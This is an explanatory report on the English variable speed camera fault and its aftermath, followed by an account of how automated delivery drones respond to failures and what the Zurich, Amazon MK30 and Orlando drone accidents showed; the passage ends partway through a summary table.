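National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) reports about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of more than six million on the affected roads, or about one in 2,300. The errors were concentrated in the seconds after a change of limit, so the chance of a mistake was much higher than average for drivers photographed in those seconds and lower for most others.

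The affected cameras covered about 440 miles, which ministers have described as 0.2 per cent of all roads in England. In *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, Ames (2026), a journalist who is highly critical of National Highways, rejects this comparison as beside the point. He argues that smart motorways depend on drivers obeying the limits and red Xs. He is right that country lanes are the wrong comparison, since nobody enforces variable limits there.

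### One driver's dashcam

The fault was discovered because a driver had a dashcam. Police had wrongly sent the driver a notice of intended prosecution, and the footage showed a mismatch between the signs and the camera. Tracey Westall, who led the later independent review, writes that the problem might otherwise have gone undetected, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas caused* (2026).

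Routine checks missed the errors because each wrong record looked like an ordinary offence, with a car, a speed and a limit. There were also only about 17 errors per camera in nearly five years, spread across 22 police areas, so no single force would have seen a striking pattern.

Police review could not catch the error. The government's guidance page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* explains that the cameras send their evidence to the police, who examine it before deciding whether to prosecute. But an officer who sees only the limit the camera recorded can't tell that the sign showed a different one. To find the fault, someone had to compare the camera's record with an independent record of the sign, which the dashcam supplied.

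National Highways' main measure of the cameras could not reveal their errors either, because it recorded only whether they were working. In 2025 enforcement cameras on all-lane-running motorways were available 98.1 per cent of the time. Across the whole network, availability was highest in November and December, after National Highways had stopped passing the variable-limit data to the police.

That decision took almost nine months. Avon and Somerset Constabulary alerted National Highways to a case on the M5 on 25 January 2025. Auto Express' *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined in major UK speed camera malfunction* reports that staff at first thought the problem was confined to one site. National Highways told the transport department on 10 September, and by 13 October ministers knew it was a national problem. On 17 October the company told its supplier to pause the data, according to the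 Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue*. If errors continued at their average rate, cameras wrongly recorded about 400 more drivers between the first alert and the pause.

The public learned of the fault only in mid-December. In a written statement to the House of Commons, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Roads Infrastructure* (2025), a transport minister said the government had stayed silent because it did not want to undermine confidence in enforcement and affect how people drove before a solution was ready. The safety concern is real, since drivers who know that a camera is off may speed past it. But the silence meant that people who already had a wrongful penalty spent another two months without knowing that they could challenge it.

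### Refunds, cancelled cases and the end of the cameras

The police contact the affected drivers, who get their fines back and have any points removed from their licences. Not every activation led to a penalty, so fewer than 2,650 drivers were wrongly penalised in the period counted so far. In January 2026 National Highways extended its search for errors back to 2019. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, told the House of Lords that drivers could send National Highways evidence of other costs, such as those of losing a licence, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Any legal claims are separate.

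Police forces dropped cases against far more drivers than the cameras had wrongly recorded. They cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses, which drivers can take instead of a fine and points, and discontinued thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. Most of those drivers had probably been speeding, but a fault in fewer than one camera activation in a thousand had put the evidence in doubt.

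Westall's review, which the government announced in January 2026, finds ten missed opportunities to act sooner. As Ames quotes it, National Highways made limited use of data, misjudged the cause and scale of the problem, and did not follow its own crisis procedures. The review also lists "voices not heard" and a limited understanding of the technology, and concludes that senior leaders "did not grasp ownership of the issue" quickly enough.

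These findings concern the response more than the software, and they fit the timeline. One case was enough to show that a camera and a sign might not match. Checking sign logs against camera records at other sites in February 2025 would have been a small job compared with issuing the refunds. Westall stresses that the police rely on National Highways for accurate data, so the company was the obvious one to check. The government and National Highways have accepted her recommendations, which also cover legal advice, procurement and the management of critical systems.

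The government published the review on 17 November 2026. Ministers had held it since July, according to a Daily Mail report that Ames cites. In the meantime, further testing had found another possible fault from the 2019 upgrade, which led Westall to reconsider her recommendations, but she left them unchanged. National Highways put the probability of the conditions that could trigger this fault at no more than 0.1 per cent and had no evidence that it had affected anyone.

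The Home Office still revoked the cameras' type approval. This approval makes it easier to use a camera's data as evidence in court. Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026) reports that the Home Office saw no way to fix the problems to its satisfaction in a reasonable time. National Highways had bought the system on condition that it kept its type approval, so it is now ending the enforcement contract with Verra Mobility, the cameras' supplier.

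The number of cameras this removes is less clear. Auto Express describes the 154 as part of a group of 400 HADECS3X cameras and reports that the others still work. But revoking the model's approval should affect every HADECS3X, so the 400 probably include other types. Ames believes the fault affected every HADECS3X.

The company announced in December 2025 that it was rolling out a fix, and in January the transport department referred to a solution with Home Office approval. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reports that the fix was still not in place in October 2026. The fallback that replaced the cameras has therefore been needed for much longer than a repair would take.

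It consists mainly of traffic officers, who patrol the affected sites more often, and staff who monitor drivers on existing CCTV. Number-plate cameras will also help identify offenders, and the signs continue to show variable limits. In 2025 National Highways was still developing a way to combine sign data with traffic measurements to see how well drivers obey limits and red Xs, so it may struggle to tell how much compliance has changed since the enforcement cameras stopped supplying evidence.

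## What does an autonomous drone do when something fails?

When something fails, a delivery drone has to rely on instructions loaded before take-off, whereas on a motorway traffic officers can stand in for broken cameras. Most of these instructions are fixed rules. Where companies use machine learning, it mainly helps the drone recognise people, obstacles and other aircraft.

### A delivery flight from plan to landing

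Much of the software's work happens before takeoff. Amazon's planning program assigns and routes each flight and checks it for conflicts with others, according to an environmental assessment by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Zipline, another delivery company, runs more than 500 checks before a flight, as FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* reports. At this stage a person mainly decides whether to fly. Alphabet's Wing trains its pilots to make that decision based on local weather and air traffic.

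According to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, its drone climbs to about 150 feet (46 metres), cruises at up to 60 mph along a predetermined route, hovers at about 25 feet over the customer's address and lowers the parcel on a tether. Amazon's MK30 cruises higher, at roughly 180 to 377 feet, and drops the parcel from about 13 feet, according to the FAA decision on its Texas operations.

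During the flight, a person can usually choose from a few commands but doesn't steer. UPS Flight Forward told the FAA in an exemption request that its pilots can give the Matternet M2 drone four commands: hold, reverse course, resume and emergency land. The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024), which sets out the FAA's requirements for Wing's Hummingbird drone, includes a test that the pilot can safely end the flight. These criteria are conditions for approval and don't prove that the drone meets them.

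The pilot has less influence over an unplanned landing. Amazon writes that staff monitor every flight path, but the drone's navigation system can make the landing decision itself. A person can therefore supervise the drone and intervene for most of the flight, but not when it has only seconds to act.

### Seven failures and the usual responses

The table describes common practice, and individual operators differ.

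| Failure | How the drone detects it | Usual response | When the response is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | No valid message from the control station for a set time | Continue, hold, return or land, as loaded before take-off | Another aircraft has entered the airspace on the way home |
| Lost or false satellite position | Weak signals, or disagreement with other sensors | Navigate by other sensors, or land | The drone lands without knowing accurately what is below |
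| Low battery | Remaining charge compared with the energy needed to get home | Return early, or land nearby if home is too far | The nearest place to land is a road |
| Motor failure | Motor speed and current, unexpected rotation | Shift thrust to the other motors and land, or open a parachute | The drone comes down over a crowd |
| Bad weather | Drift from the route, onboard sensors, weather stations | Return or land early | The way back leads through the worst of the weather |
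| Unexpected aircraft | Radio receiver, cameras, microphones or radar | Turn, descend or hold | The manoeuvre takes the drone into another drone's path |
| Blocked landing site | Cameras and radar | Stop the descent and look for another site | Each new attempt uses up battery |

The Hummingbird criteria require the drone to respond to a lost link immediately, automatically and in a predetermined way. Wing has to describe that response in the flight manual, along with the minimum link quality for takeoff. The pilot then knows what the drone will do, but its return route may no longer be clear. If an air ambulance helicopter lands at a crash on that route, a pilot with a working link could hold the drone. Without the link, the helicopter's crew and the drone's own sensors have to prevent a collision.

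Standard responses to a lost control link would at least make a drone more predictable to others. RTCA, a US standards body, has published lost-link procedures called DO-400, comparable to those for aircraft that lose radio contact. The FAA had not yet adopted them as official guidance when Unmanned Airspace reported on them.

One fault can also disconnect many drones. Amazon lists a mobile phone mast failure among the triggers for an early landing, and DroneXL reports, citing FAA filings, that a single Wing base can have up to 24 aircraft. If a fleet of that size lost its links and flew home together, the drones would converge on one car park within minutes. If they landed where they were instead, they would avoid the congestion but come down across gardens and streets.

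False satellite signals are harder to handle than missing ones. When signals disappear, the drone can switch to cameras and motion sensors. Convincing false signals may trigger no response, and the drone then flies over the wrong streets while its software treats the route as correct. Comparing the reported position with the motion sensors will expose a false jump of 200 metres in a second, but a false drift of one metre per second is much harder to catch. The Hummingbird criteria require tests of satellite navigation failures and protection against deliberate electronic interference, but don't prescribe a response to a false position.

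Whether a drone has enough charge to get home depends on the wind. Suppose it flies at 60 mph through the air to a customer six miles away. In still air, each leg takes six minutes. With a wind of 10 metres per second (about 22 mph) behind it, the drone arrives in less than four and a half minutes but needs nearly ten to fly back against the wind. A rule based only on distance or remaining charge would send it home too late, so the software has to keep recalculating the charge needed to return in the current wind.

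Under the Hummingbird criteria, Wing can either set operating limits that prevent a drone from accidentally entering rain, snow or ice it isn't approved for, or show that the drone can detect and escape such weather. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted the FAA to deal with drones that run into bad weather unexpectedly. The FAA replied that testing in unapproved conditions would be more rigorous than these aircraft need. Keeping drones out of such weather therefore depends a good deal on the forecast and on the pilot's decision to launch.

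Wing and Amazon describe different ways of choosing an emergency landing site. Wing's drones aim for places less likely to have people or traffic, such as trees or fields. Amazon's descend slowly while cameras and radar look for people, animals, obstacles and unsuitable ground, and they search nearby if the first spot is blocked. Amazon's method can respond to a car that has just parked at the site, but it depends on sensors that may miss small objects. In Waco, Texas, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped a thin internet cable after a delivery and then made this kind of landing, according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*.

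The FAA and the Small UAV Coalition, a trade group, disagreed about how to count early landings in reliability tests. The coalition argued that a landing at a safer place shouldn't count as a failure if it prevents a loss of control. The FAA agreed that such landings may improve safety, but it counts any landing outside the sites in the test plan as a failure, because the test measures how reliably the drone completes its flights. Both positions are reasonable, as long as nobody uses the test to judge the quality of the emergency landings.

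ALPA also asked for a detailed, ordered list of every action a drone would take until it had no options left. The FAA left those details to compliance documents that it and Wing agree on, and it treats Wing's description of its operations as proprietary. Outsiders can therefore learn that the drone must have a safe response to a lost link, but they can't see which response Wing has chosen for a particular neighbourhood.

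### Fences, spare sensors and parachutes

If a drone's geofence relies on the same satellite receiver as its navigation system, a false position makes both fail, and the drone can leave the permitted area while its software still calculates a position well inside it. A separate device with its own position sensor can cut the motors at the boundary, but operators still need a margin outside the planned flight area because the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. At 60 mph and 150 feet, it would travel about 80 metres before hitting the ground, ignoring air resistance. The Hummingbird criteria require a test of geofencing or detect and avoid only if Wing asks for approval of that function.

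Spare sensors provide a second measurement, much as the conflict monitor does at a junction. With two altimeters, the software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which one is wrong. A third allows a majority vote, which works when one altimeter breaks but less well when a condition affects all three. Mass Market Retailers reports that dust in Phoenix occasionally interfered with the altitude sensors on Amazon's MK30 drone. Three identical sensors in the same dust could all be wrong together, so sensors of different types are better protection. Amazon says its backup systems ensure that no single point of failure can make the MK30 lose control, but that claim doesn't cover a shared cause such as weather.

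If a motor fails, a drone with six or eight rotors can often land using the others, but a drone with four usually can't stay fully under control. The last resort is flight termination, which means deliberately ending the flight, with a parachute if the drone has one. UPS Flight Forward says the M2 drone's fault management system determines when the aircraft can no longer fly safely and automatically opens the parachute. A dedicated battery allows this to work even if the drone loses main power.

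A parachute reduces the drone's impact speed but leaves no control over where it lands. A drone descending at 5 metres per second from 377 feet in a wind of 8 metres per second drifts about 180 metres, which could carry it from an empty field onto a busy road. Parachutes also need height to open, so they help least when the drone is low near a customer's house. A false alarm would bring down a healthy drone, so the Hummingbird criteria require safeguards against accidentally ending a flight.

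ALPA was concerned that many drones have no emergency system to slow a fall. The FAA declined to require a specific design because it wanted to leave room for other safety features. DroneXL reports that Wing's FAA filings show no parachute and that the company's safety case relies on a very light airframe and delivery by tether.

### How traffic management separates drones

Drone traffic management prevents many conflicts before take-off. Each operator shares its planned route as a series of airspace blocks, each with a time slot. If one operator has reserved a block from 14:03:00 to 14:03:30 and another plans to cross it at 14:03:20, the software finds the overlap. The second drone can then leave later, fly higher or take another route.

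In August 2024 the FAA authorised Wing and Zipline to fly in the same Dallas airspace without observers on the ground (The Robot Report, *FAA allows Wing and Zipline to take BVLOS flights over Dallas*, 2024). Companies run the system and the FAA oversees it, according to an FAA statement quoted by Drone News Africa. Controllers don't approve each flight as they would at a busy airport. Instead, software applies the rules that people set for sharing routes.

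These reservations work only if drones keep to them. A drone that meets a headwind may reach its block 40 seconds late, when another drone has reserved it. Operators therefore need conformance monitoring, which compares each drone's actual position with its plan. If the operator reserves only the outbound route and the normal way back, a drone that turns back early in an emergency may also fly through blocks that other drones have reserved.

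Traffic management can't detect anything that doesn't share its position or plans, including many hobby drones and small aeroplanes, as well as birds and new cranes. It can also miss emergency drones. Wing gives way to drones that police and fire services send to incidents, but only when it knows about them through the traffic management system or direct contact.

### Avoiding aircraft that share no flight plan

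Drones rely mainly on detect-and-avoid systems to keep clear of crewed aircraft. UAS Vision's *Amazon Comments on Proposed FAA Drone Regulations* gives Amazon's view that traffic management separates drones from each other, while detect and avoid protects crewed aircraft.

Drones most commonly detect other aircraft with a receiver for ADS-B, a radio signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position, altitude and speed. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that most of the more than 1,000 waivers the FAA had approved by December 2025 for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) relied on it. Drone companies told GAO that it detects aircraft several miles away. But gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters may not broadcast, and hills can block the signal at low altitude.

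GAO's interviews also covered the alternatives:

- Cameras can spot aircraft that don't broadcast, but clouds can hide them and software may confuse them with birds.
- Microphones work in every direction but also pick up wind and motorway noise.
- Ground radar works at night, but it can have a short range and is hard to move.

These are the experiences and opinions of selected companies and organisations, not measured error rates. Some interviewees recommended combining ADS-B with another sensor. If one low-flying aircraft in ten didn't broadcast its position, a perfect ADS-B receiver would miss 10 per cent of low-flying aircraft. Adding a camera that detected four in five of those aircraft would reduce the share missed to 2 per cent. A second sensor also helps if someone jams satellite navigation, because jamming can leave the drone without its own position and other aircraft without a position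 to broadcast.

The extra sensor has to give enough warning. FreightWaves reports that Zipline's microphones detect aircraft up to two miles away. If a light aircraft at 120 knots and a drone at 60 knots approach each other head-on, they cover two miles in about 35 seconds. Sound from that distance takes almost nine seconds to reach the drone, so the software has about 26 seconds to recognise the aircraft and steer the drone out of its way. If the microphones don't pick up the aircraft until it is half a mile away, only six or seven seconds remain.

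Amazon tests its system by repeatedly flying aeroplanes and helicopters at the drone from different angles and at different heights and speeds. It also demonstrated the system to FAA inspectors, including with a hot air balloon, according to The Robot Report. These tests are more realistic than simulation, and the FAA accepted them as part of Amazon's case for approval. But companies and regulators have published little data that outsiders could use to calculate a miss rate or the smallest separation between aircraft. Even 100 test encounters without a miss would show only that the true miss rate was probably below about 3 per cent, and each type of aircraft needs its own test.

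Amazon says its MK30 drone has already prevented collisions with crewed aircraft, according to Daleo in *Amazon Breaks From Commercial Drone Industry on Safety*. The company left the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, because it wants all drones flying beyond visual line of sight to be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The alliance would rather require crewed aircraft to broadcast at low altitude, and calls the extra sensors too expensive and not strictly necessary. Amazon already has a system that detects these aircraft, so the rule it wants would burden its competitors more. Its safety argument is still sound, because a receiver can't detect an aircraft that sends no signal, even if the law requires one.

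The FAA's proposed BVLOS rule, Part 108, would require drones to detect silent aircraft (those not broadcasting their position) only in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that population density is a poor guide to the risk of a midair collision. A crop duster may fly low over fields where hardly anyone lives, while a crowded suburb may have little low-flying traffic. CSIS would instead require detection wherever drones are likely to meet silent aircraft. That would match the requirement more closely to the risk, but the FAA would need good data on where silent aircraft fly, and they are the hardest to record.

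The final Part 108 rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) calls for all aircraft to have electronic awareness of each other in the longer term. GAO found that the FAA had not yet set clear roles or technical milestones for achieving this.

### Estimating the risk to people on the ground

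Population density is the right measure for a different question, namely how many people a falling drone is likely to kill. A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

Expected deaths per flight hour = rate of uncontrolled descent × people per square metre × impact area × chance that a person struck dies

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe a particular drone. It falls out of control once in 10,000 flight hours, over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.001 per square metre. It can strike anyone within 10 square metres, and half of those struck die:

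0.0001 × 0.001 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.0000005

That is one expected death in two million flight hours. A company making a million ten-minute flights a year would kill one person about every 12 years on average.

If the drone had a parachute that opened in nine descents out of ten and reduced the chance of death from 50 to 2 per cent when it opened, the average chance would be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 6.8 per cent, about a seventh of the risk without it. Almost three quarters of the remaining risk would come from descents in which the parachute failed to open, so making it more reliable would save more lives than making the landing softer.

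| Area | People per km² | Flight hours per expected death, no parachute | With parachute | SORA ground risk class before reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 20 | 100 million | 735 million | 4 |
| Suburb | 1,000 | 2 million | 14.7 million | 6 |
| City centre | 10,000 | 200,000 | 1.5 million | 7 |

The last column comes from the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method that many aviation authorities outside the United States use to decide how much evidence a drone operator must provide. JARUS, a group of national authorities, developed SORA and published the current version, *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), as the successor to version 2.0 from January 2019. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the main change in the ground-risk step is that it now describes population density in numbers instead of words.

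An operator first looks up a flight's ground risk class in a table of drone size, speed and population density, such as the one in CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*. Each tenfold increase in population density generally raises the class by one. The operator then subtracts points for measures that reduce the risk, and separately assesses the risk of a collision in the air. The two results determine the level of assurance the operator must demonstrate in areas such as training, maintenance and design. Higher levels have stricter requirements and require stronger proof that the operator meets them.

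The classes in the table apply to drones of one to three metres that fly at no more than 35 metres per second. Wing's Hummingbird probably belongs in this group, since it is about 1.04 metres wide and 1.28 metres long and has a maximum cruise speed of 68 knots, almost exactly 35 metres per second. A drone a few centimetres smaller, and slow enough for the group below, would score one class lower. Sharp boundaries like this are convenient but somewhat arbitrary. In comments that EASA published, the Drone Industry Association Switzerland complained that increasing a drone's size from 1.00 to 1.01 metres caused a similar jump in a tool for calculating impact areas.

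Shelter lowers the class by one if the drone is unlikely to break through the roof of a house, unless it flies over a large outdoor crowd. A parachute can also lower the class if the operator shows that it works. One class represents roughly a tenfold difference in risk, so the sevenfold improvement from the parachute in the example would be slightly too small to lower the class by one.

In a 2023 draft, EASA defined the impact area as the area in which a person would be expected to die during or after a loss of control. Because this definition already accounts for the chance of death, using that area in the formula above and also multiplying by the chance of death would count the same factor twice. EASA's guidelines base the area on a fixed-wing drone because fixed-wing drones tend to strike a larger area as they come down, so the estimate is cautious for most other drones.

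Averaging the population along a route can hide its most dangerous part. If a drone spends nine minutes over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre and one minute over a market with 10,000, the average is 1,018, about the same as the suburb. But during the minute over the market, the expected deaths per hour are ten times as high as over the suburb. SORA uses the maximum density, which puts the flight in class 7 instead of 6. Egis, a consultancy, notes that drone operators used to average the density, and that JARUS considers averaging more suitable for crewed aviation, where passengers face the risk throughout the flight.

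The population figures can also be wrong for the time of day. A school playing field may be empty at ten o'clock and hold 300 children at eleven. EASA's maps initially gave a single density for each area, although later releases may vary it over time. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* presents a more detailed model, which calculates the likely impact points separately for four kinds of flight-ending failure, accounts for wind and uses high-resolution population maps.

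This detail is of little use if the rate of uncontrolled descent is wrong, and test flights alone can rarely establish that rate. Mass Market Retailers reports more than 5,100 test flights for the MK30. If each had lasted ten minutes and ended safely, the 850 hours would show only that the rate was probably below one in about 280 hours. Demonstrating the example's rate of one in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without an uncontrolled descent. Wing has flown more than enough hours, since well over a million deliveries at ten minutes each would come to at least 160,000, but its safety page doesn't give the number of uncontrolled descents.

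## What have accidents with automated drones shown?

In the best-documented drone accidents, the software mostly followed its programmed rules but acted on a bad sensor reading, a wrong setting or an outdated check for obstacles. The people in charge rarely had time to intervene once a drone was in trouble, though in several cases they could have done so earlier. The decisions that mattered appear to have come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, except perhaps for obstacle detection on Amazon's drones.

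### Two emergency descents in Zurich

In 2019 Swiss Post was paying Matternet, an American company, to fly laboratory samples between medical sites in Zurich. Matternet's M2 drone has four rotors and weighs up to 13.2 kg with its load. If the software detected a serious fault, it stopped all four motors and ejected a parachute. A flight director watched each flight on a screen and could send the drone a few simple commands, such as hold or land.

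On 25 January a drone lost its satellite position over Lake Zurich, very probably because a short circuit cut the power to the receiver. It stopped its motors and came down on the lake under its parachute. IPC's *Swiss Post to resume drone flights for medical services* (2019), from a postal industry body, says the safety mechanisms "worked flawlessly" and reports that the drones now have a redundant power circuit. But STSB's later *Final Report No. 2390*, from the Swiss accident investigator, found that the drone was still flying stably when its motors stopped, so a landing under power would have been possible in principle.

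That report mainly concerns a second crash, on 9 May, when an M2 was flying back empty to the University Hospital.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:37:35 | The drone takes off |
| 10:38:22 | All three motion sensors start to record stronger vibrations |
| 10:38:24 | The third sensor's readings diverge from the other two |
| 10:38:46 | The disagreement passes a set limit, and the software stops the motors and ejects the parachute |
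| 10:38:48 | The log records the impact |

The drone had three motion sensors, but its software, which Matternet had adapted from a 2017 version of an open-source program, could use only two. Matternet had picked the first and third because their readings agreed well in test flights that January. In May the first sensor's readings matched the second's but not the third's. With only two sensors in use, the software could not determine which one was wrong, and Matternet had set any large disagreement to trigger the emergency shutdown.

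Better software might not have saved the flight, because the vibrations were already making the drone pitch violently. The investigators could not determine what caused the vibrations, but they thought a bird strike or earlier propeller damage was most likely. One propeller blade was missing from the crash site.

The parachute opened, but its cord ran over a sharp edge on the frame and snapped. The drone fell about 100 metres into a wood where a kindergarten group was playing. Two teachers saw it hit the ground about 50 metres away, and neither they nor the children heard its warning signal. According to the log, the fall lasted two seconds, but an object dropped from 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds to land, so the height or one of the times must be wrong.

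The flight director had 24 seconds between the first strong vibrations and the shutdown, but his screen did not show vibration data. STSB found that he had no reason to act before the shutdown and could not control the drone afterwards.

The drone would have posed a serious risk even with an intact parachute. At 5 metres per second, a fully loaded M2 lands with a kinetic energy of 165 joules. Many regulations use 80 joules as the threshold for a fatal injury, a figure from military research around the time of the First World War. The 2021 US limits for small drones flying over people are about 15 or 34 joules, depending on the category.

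Matternet removed the sharp edges, added a second cord, fitted a louder siren and cut the top speed from 20 to 16 metres per second. It also began automatically checking the log of every flight. The software now uses the first and second motion sensors, which are padded against vibration, and keeps the third as a backup. That removes the conflict that brought this drone down. But under the changes Matternet listed, the software still compares only two sensors at a time, so a disagreement between those two would pose the same problem.

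The investigators also wanted the drone to attempt a controlled end to the flight before using its parachute. The Swiss regulator, FOCA, replied that its SORA-based approval process covers procedures for technical faults, and that a third party had validated the parachute. FOCA's *Safety Recommendation SR No. 587* lists the recommendation on impact energy as implemented and closed. Matternet's list of changes gives no new landing speed or energy.

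Another recommendation was to use more motors. If each motor fails once in 1,600 hours, a four-rotor drone loses one about every 400 hours. A six-rotor drone can often land on five, and the investigators estimated that it would lose two in the same hour about once every 85,000 hours. This estimate assumes that motors fail independently, but in December 2024 the software on Amazon's six-rotor MK30 switched off all six motors at once.

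### A landing at 217 feet

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone returned to its landing pad at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, after a practice delivery. It stopped its motors 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same from 183 feet. Nobody was hurt. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which reprints a Bloomberg investigation, attributes the crashes to false readings from a laser altitude sensor. The readings led the software to register the drones as landed and shut down their motors, as it would after a normal landing.

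The NTSB gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of its record. Sources disagree about the weather. Bloomberg describes light rain and, citing NTSB documents, reports that the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* states that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. If rain was not involved, keeping the drones out of wet weather would not have prevented the crashes.

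The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in when it touched the ground. Its software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, according to one of three anonymous people who spoke to Bloomberg. At 217 feet the prongs would not have been pushed in, so the laser's false reading alone would not have registered as a landing. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented an accident. The company said it had found other ways to do what the prongs did and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors.

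The critics have the better argument about this failure, because a contact switch does not depend on a laser or on the weather. But switches can stick or break, so the old design wasn't necessarily safer overall. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong laser reading can't cause an accident, and the FAA approved the changes in March 2025. The company declined to describe how the new system works, so outsiders can't judge whether the same fault could affect all of its inputs.

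In Amazon's favour, it found the fault while testing new software at a closed range, before the software could cause a crash on a customer's street. Staff could do nothing in the four seconds or less that each drone took to fall. The crashes were four minutes apart, but to save the second drone, staff would have had to work out the cause almost at once and find a way to land it without relying on the faulty altitude reading.

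### A crane on the route

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The times below come from NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), which reproduce the investigator's files on the two drones.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
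| About 06:58 | Amazon staff scan the area from a rooftop and find no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane goes up |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with it about 160 feet east of the crane |
| About midday | The next scan is due |

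The crane was about 197 feet high, and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet. Amazon's procedure allowed roughly five hours between scans, while the crane took at most half an hour to go up. The MK30 is supposed to respond to unexpected obstacles, but the first drone was still heading east at its planned height when its data stopped. The second dropped about 140 feet in its last four seconds, and FLYING notes that it is unclear whether the drop came before or after the impact.

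The second launch was the clearest missed chance in these cases for a person to intervene, because the drone left more than seven minutes after data from the first one had stopped. A rule that suspends launches on a route whenever a drone disappears would have prevented the second collision, even if nobody knew about the crane.

Amazon resumed deliveries two days later. Its internal review found no fault in its systems, and it added visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into one obstacle point to a systemic problem. Both claims can be true if Amazon reviewed only the equipment, because a drone can work to specification and still hit a crane if the company relies on a scan three hours old. The NTSB's files describe the facts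 but give no probable cause.

More frequent scans for cranes would do little to prevent collisions with thin cables near customers' homes. In November 2026, a year after the cable strike in Waco, an MK30 in Huntington Woods, Michigan, dropped off a bottle of shampoo and flew up into a fibre-optic cable. The customer told a local station that the drone had been directly beneath the wire, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The drone lost a propeller and came down on the neighbour's garage. Amazon said the drone had "landed on a resident's garage", while the FAA wrote in its preliminary report that it hit the cable and the garage and got caught in power lines.

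The Waco strike began in much the same way, which suggests that Amazon had not solved the problem of detecting cables. It also suggests that the drone there landed under control partly because of which part of it the cable caught.

### Five hundred drones and a missing file

On 21 December 2024 a drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest at a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. He needed open-heart surgery. Sky Elements, the operator, had set up 500 small drones to fly stored paths with one pilot supervising.

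Shortly before the show, about five of the drones would not accept their launch data. The crew got all 500 onto the network about five minutes before the start and restarted the fleet. All but two drones then showed a green status, and the crew removed those two. But nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. A green status evidently did not confirm that a drone had the right flight path. At lift-off the drones rose unevenly, and some collided as they moved to their first positions.

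The pilot had also set up the show in the wrong place. According to the preliminary report, the layout was rotated by seven degrees. The final report, published in September 2026, says the flight area was 59 feet out of position, closer to the audience, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) attributes the displacement to a wrong centre point in the software. The pilot had not updated the geofence, which reduced the safety margin below the company's standard.

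The drone that struck the boy had been in the air for less than a minute. It climbed to about 138 feet, hovered and then fell after an impact, reaching 66 mph before it crossed the geofence. Its last recorded speed was about 45 mph. It weighed just under a kilogram, so at that speed it had about 200 joules of kinetic energy, more than the 13 kg Matternet drone would have had under a working parachute.

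The pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the others finish the show. He told investigators that pausing hundreds of drones and bringing them back along crossing paths could have created further hazards. This is reasonable, and a decision to stop would probably have come too late to protect the boy. The pilot thought that another five or ten minutes and one more run through his checklist might have prevented the accident.

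Sky Elements accepted the NTSB's findings and said its crew had not followed its procedures that night. It now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, an independent check of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. The FAA (2026) lists a licence suspension over the show among its enforcement actions.

The company also backs a trade body that published safety standards in January 2026. Sky Elements Drones' *Drone Light Show Alliance Launches First Industry Standards for Safe, Compliant Operations* (2026) says that its updated FAA waiver allows the second pilot to make checks remotely. This could catch a missing file if the second pilot inspects what is loaded on the drones. A remote pilot who looks only at the same green indicators would have approved the Orlando launch too. Sky Elements has also published its fault tests and urged competitors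 to do the same. Outsiders can examine these tests, although the company ran them itself.

### Did the fallback help?

| Accident | What the person in charge could do | What the fallback did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Zurich, January 2019 | Nothing in the seconds before the motors stopped | Stopped the motors and opened the parachute | Worked as designed, but the drone was lost and might have landed under power |
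| Zurich wood, May 2019 | Nothing, because the screen did not show vibrations | Stopped the motors, then lost the parachute | Started as designed, then failed |
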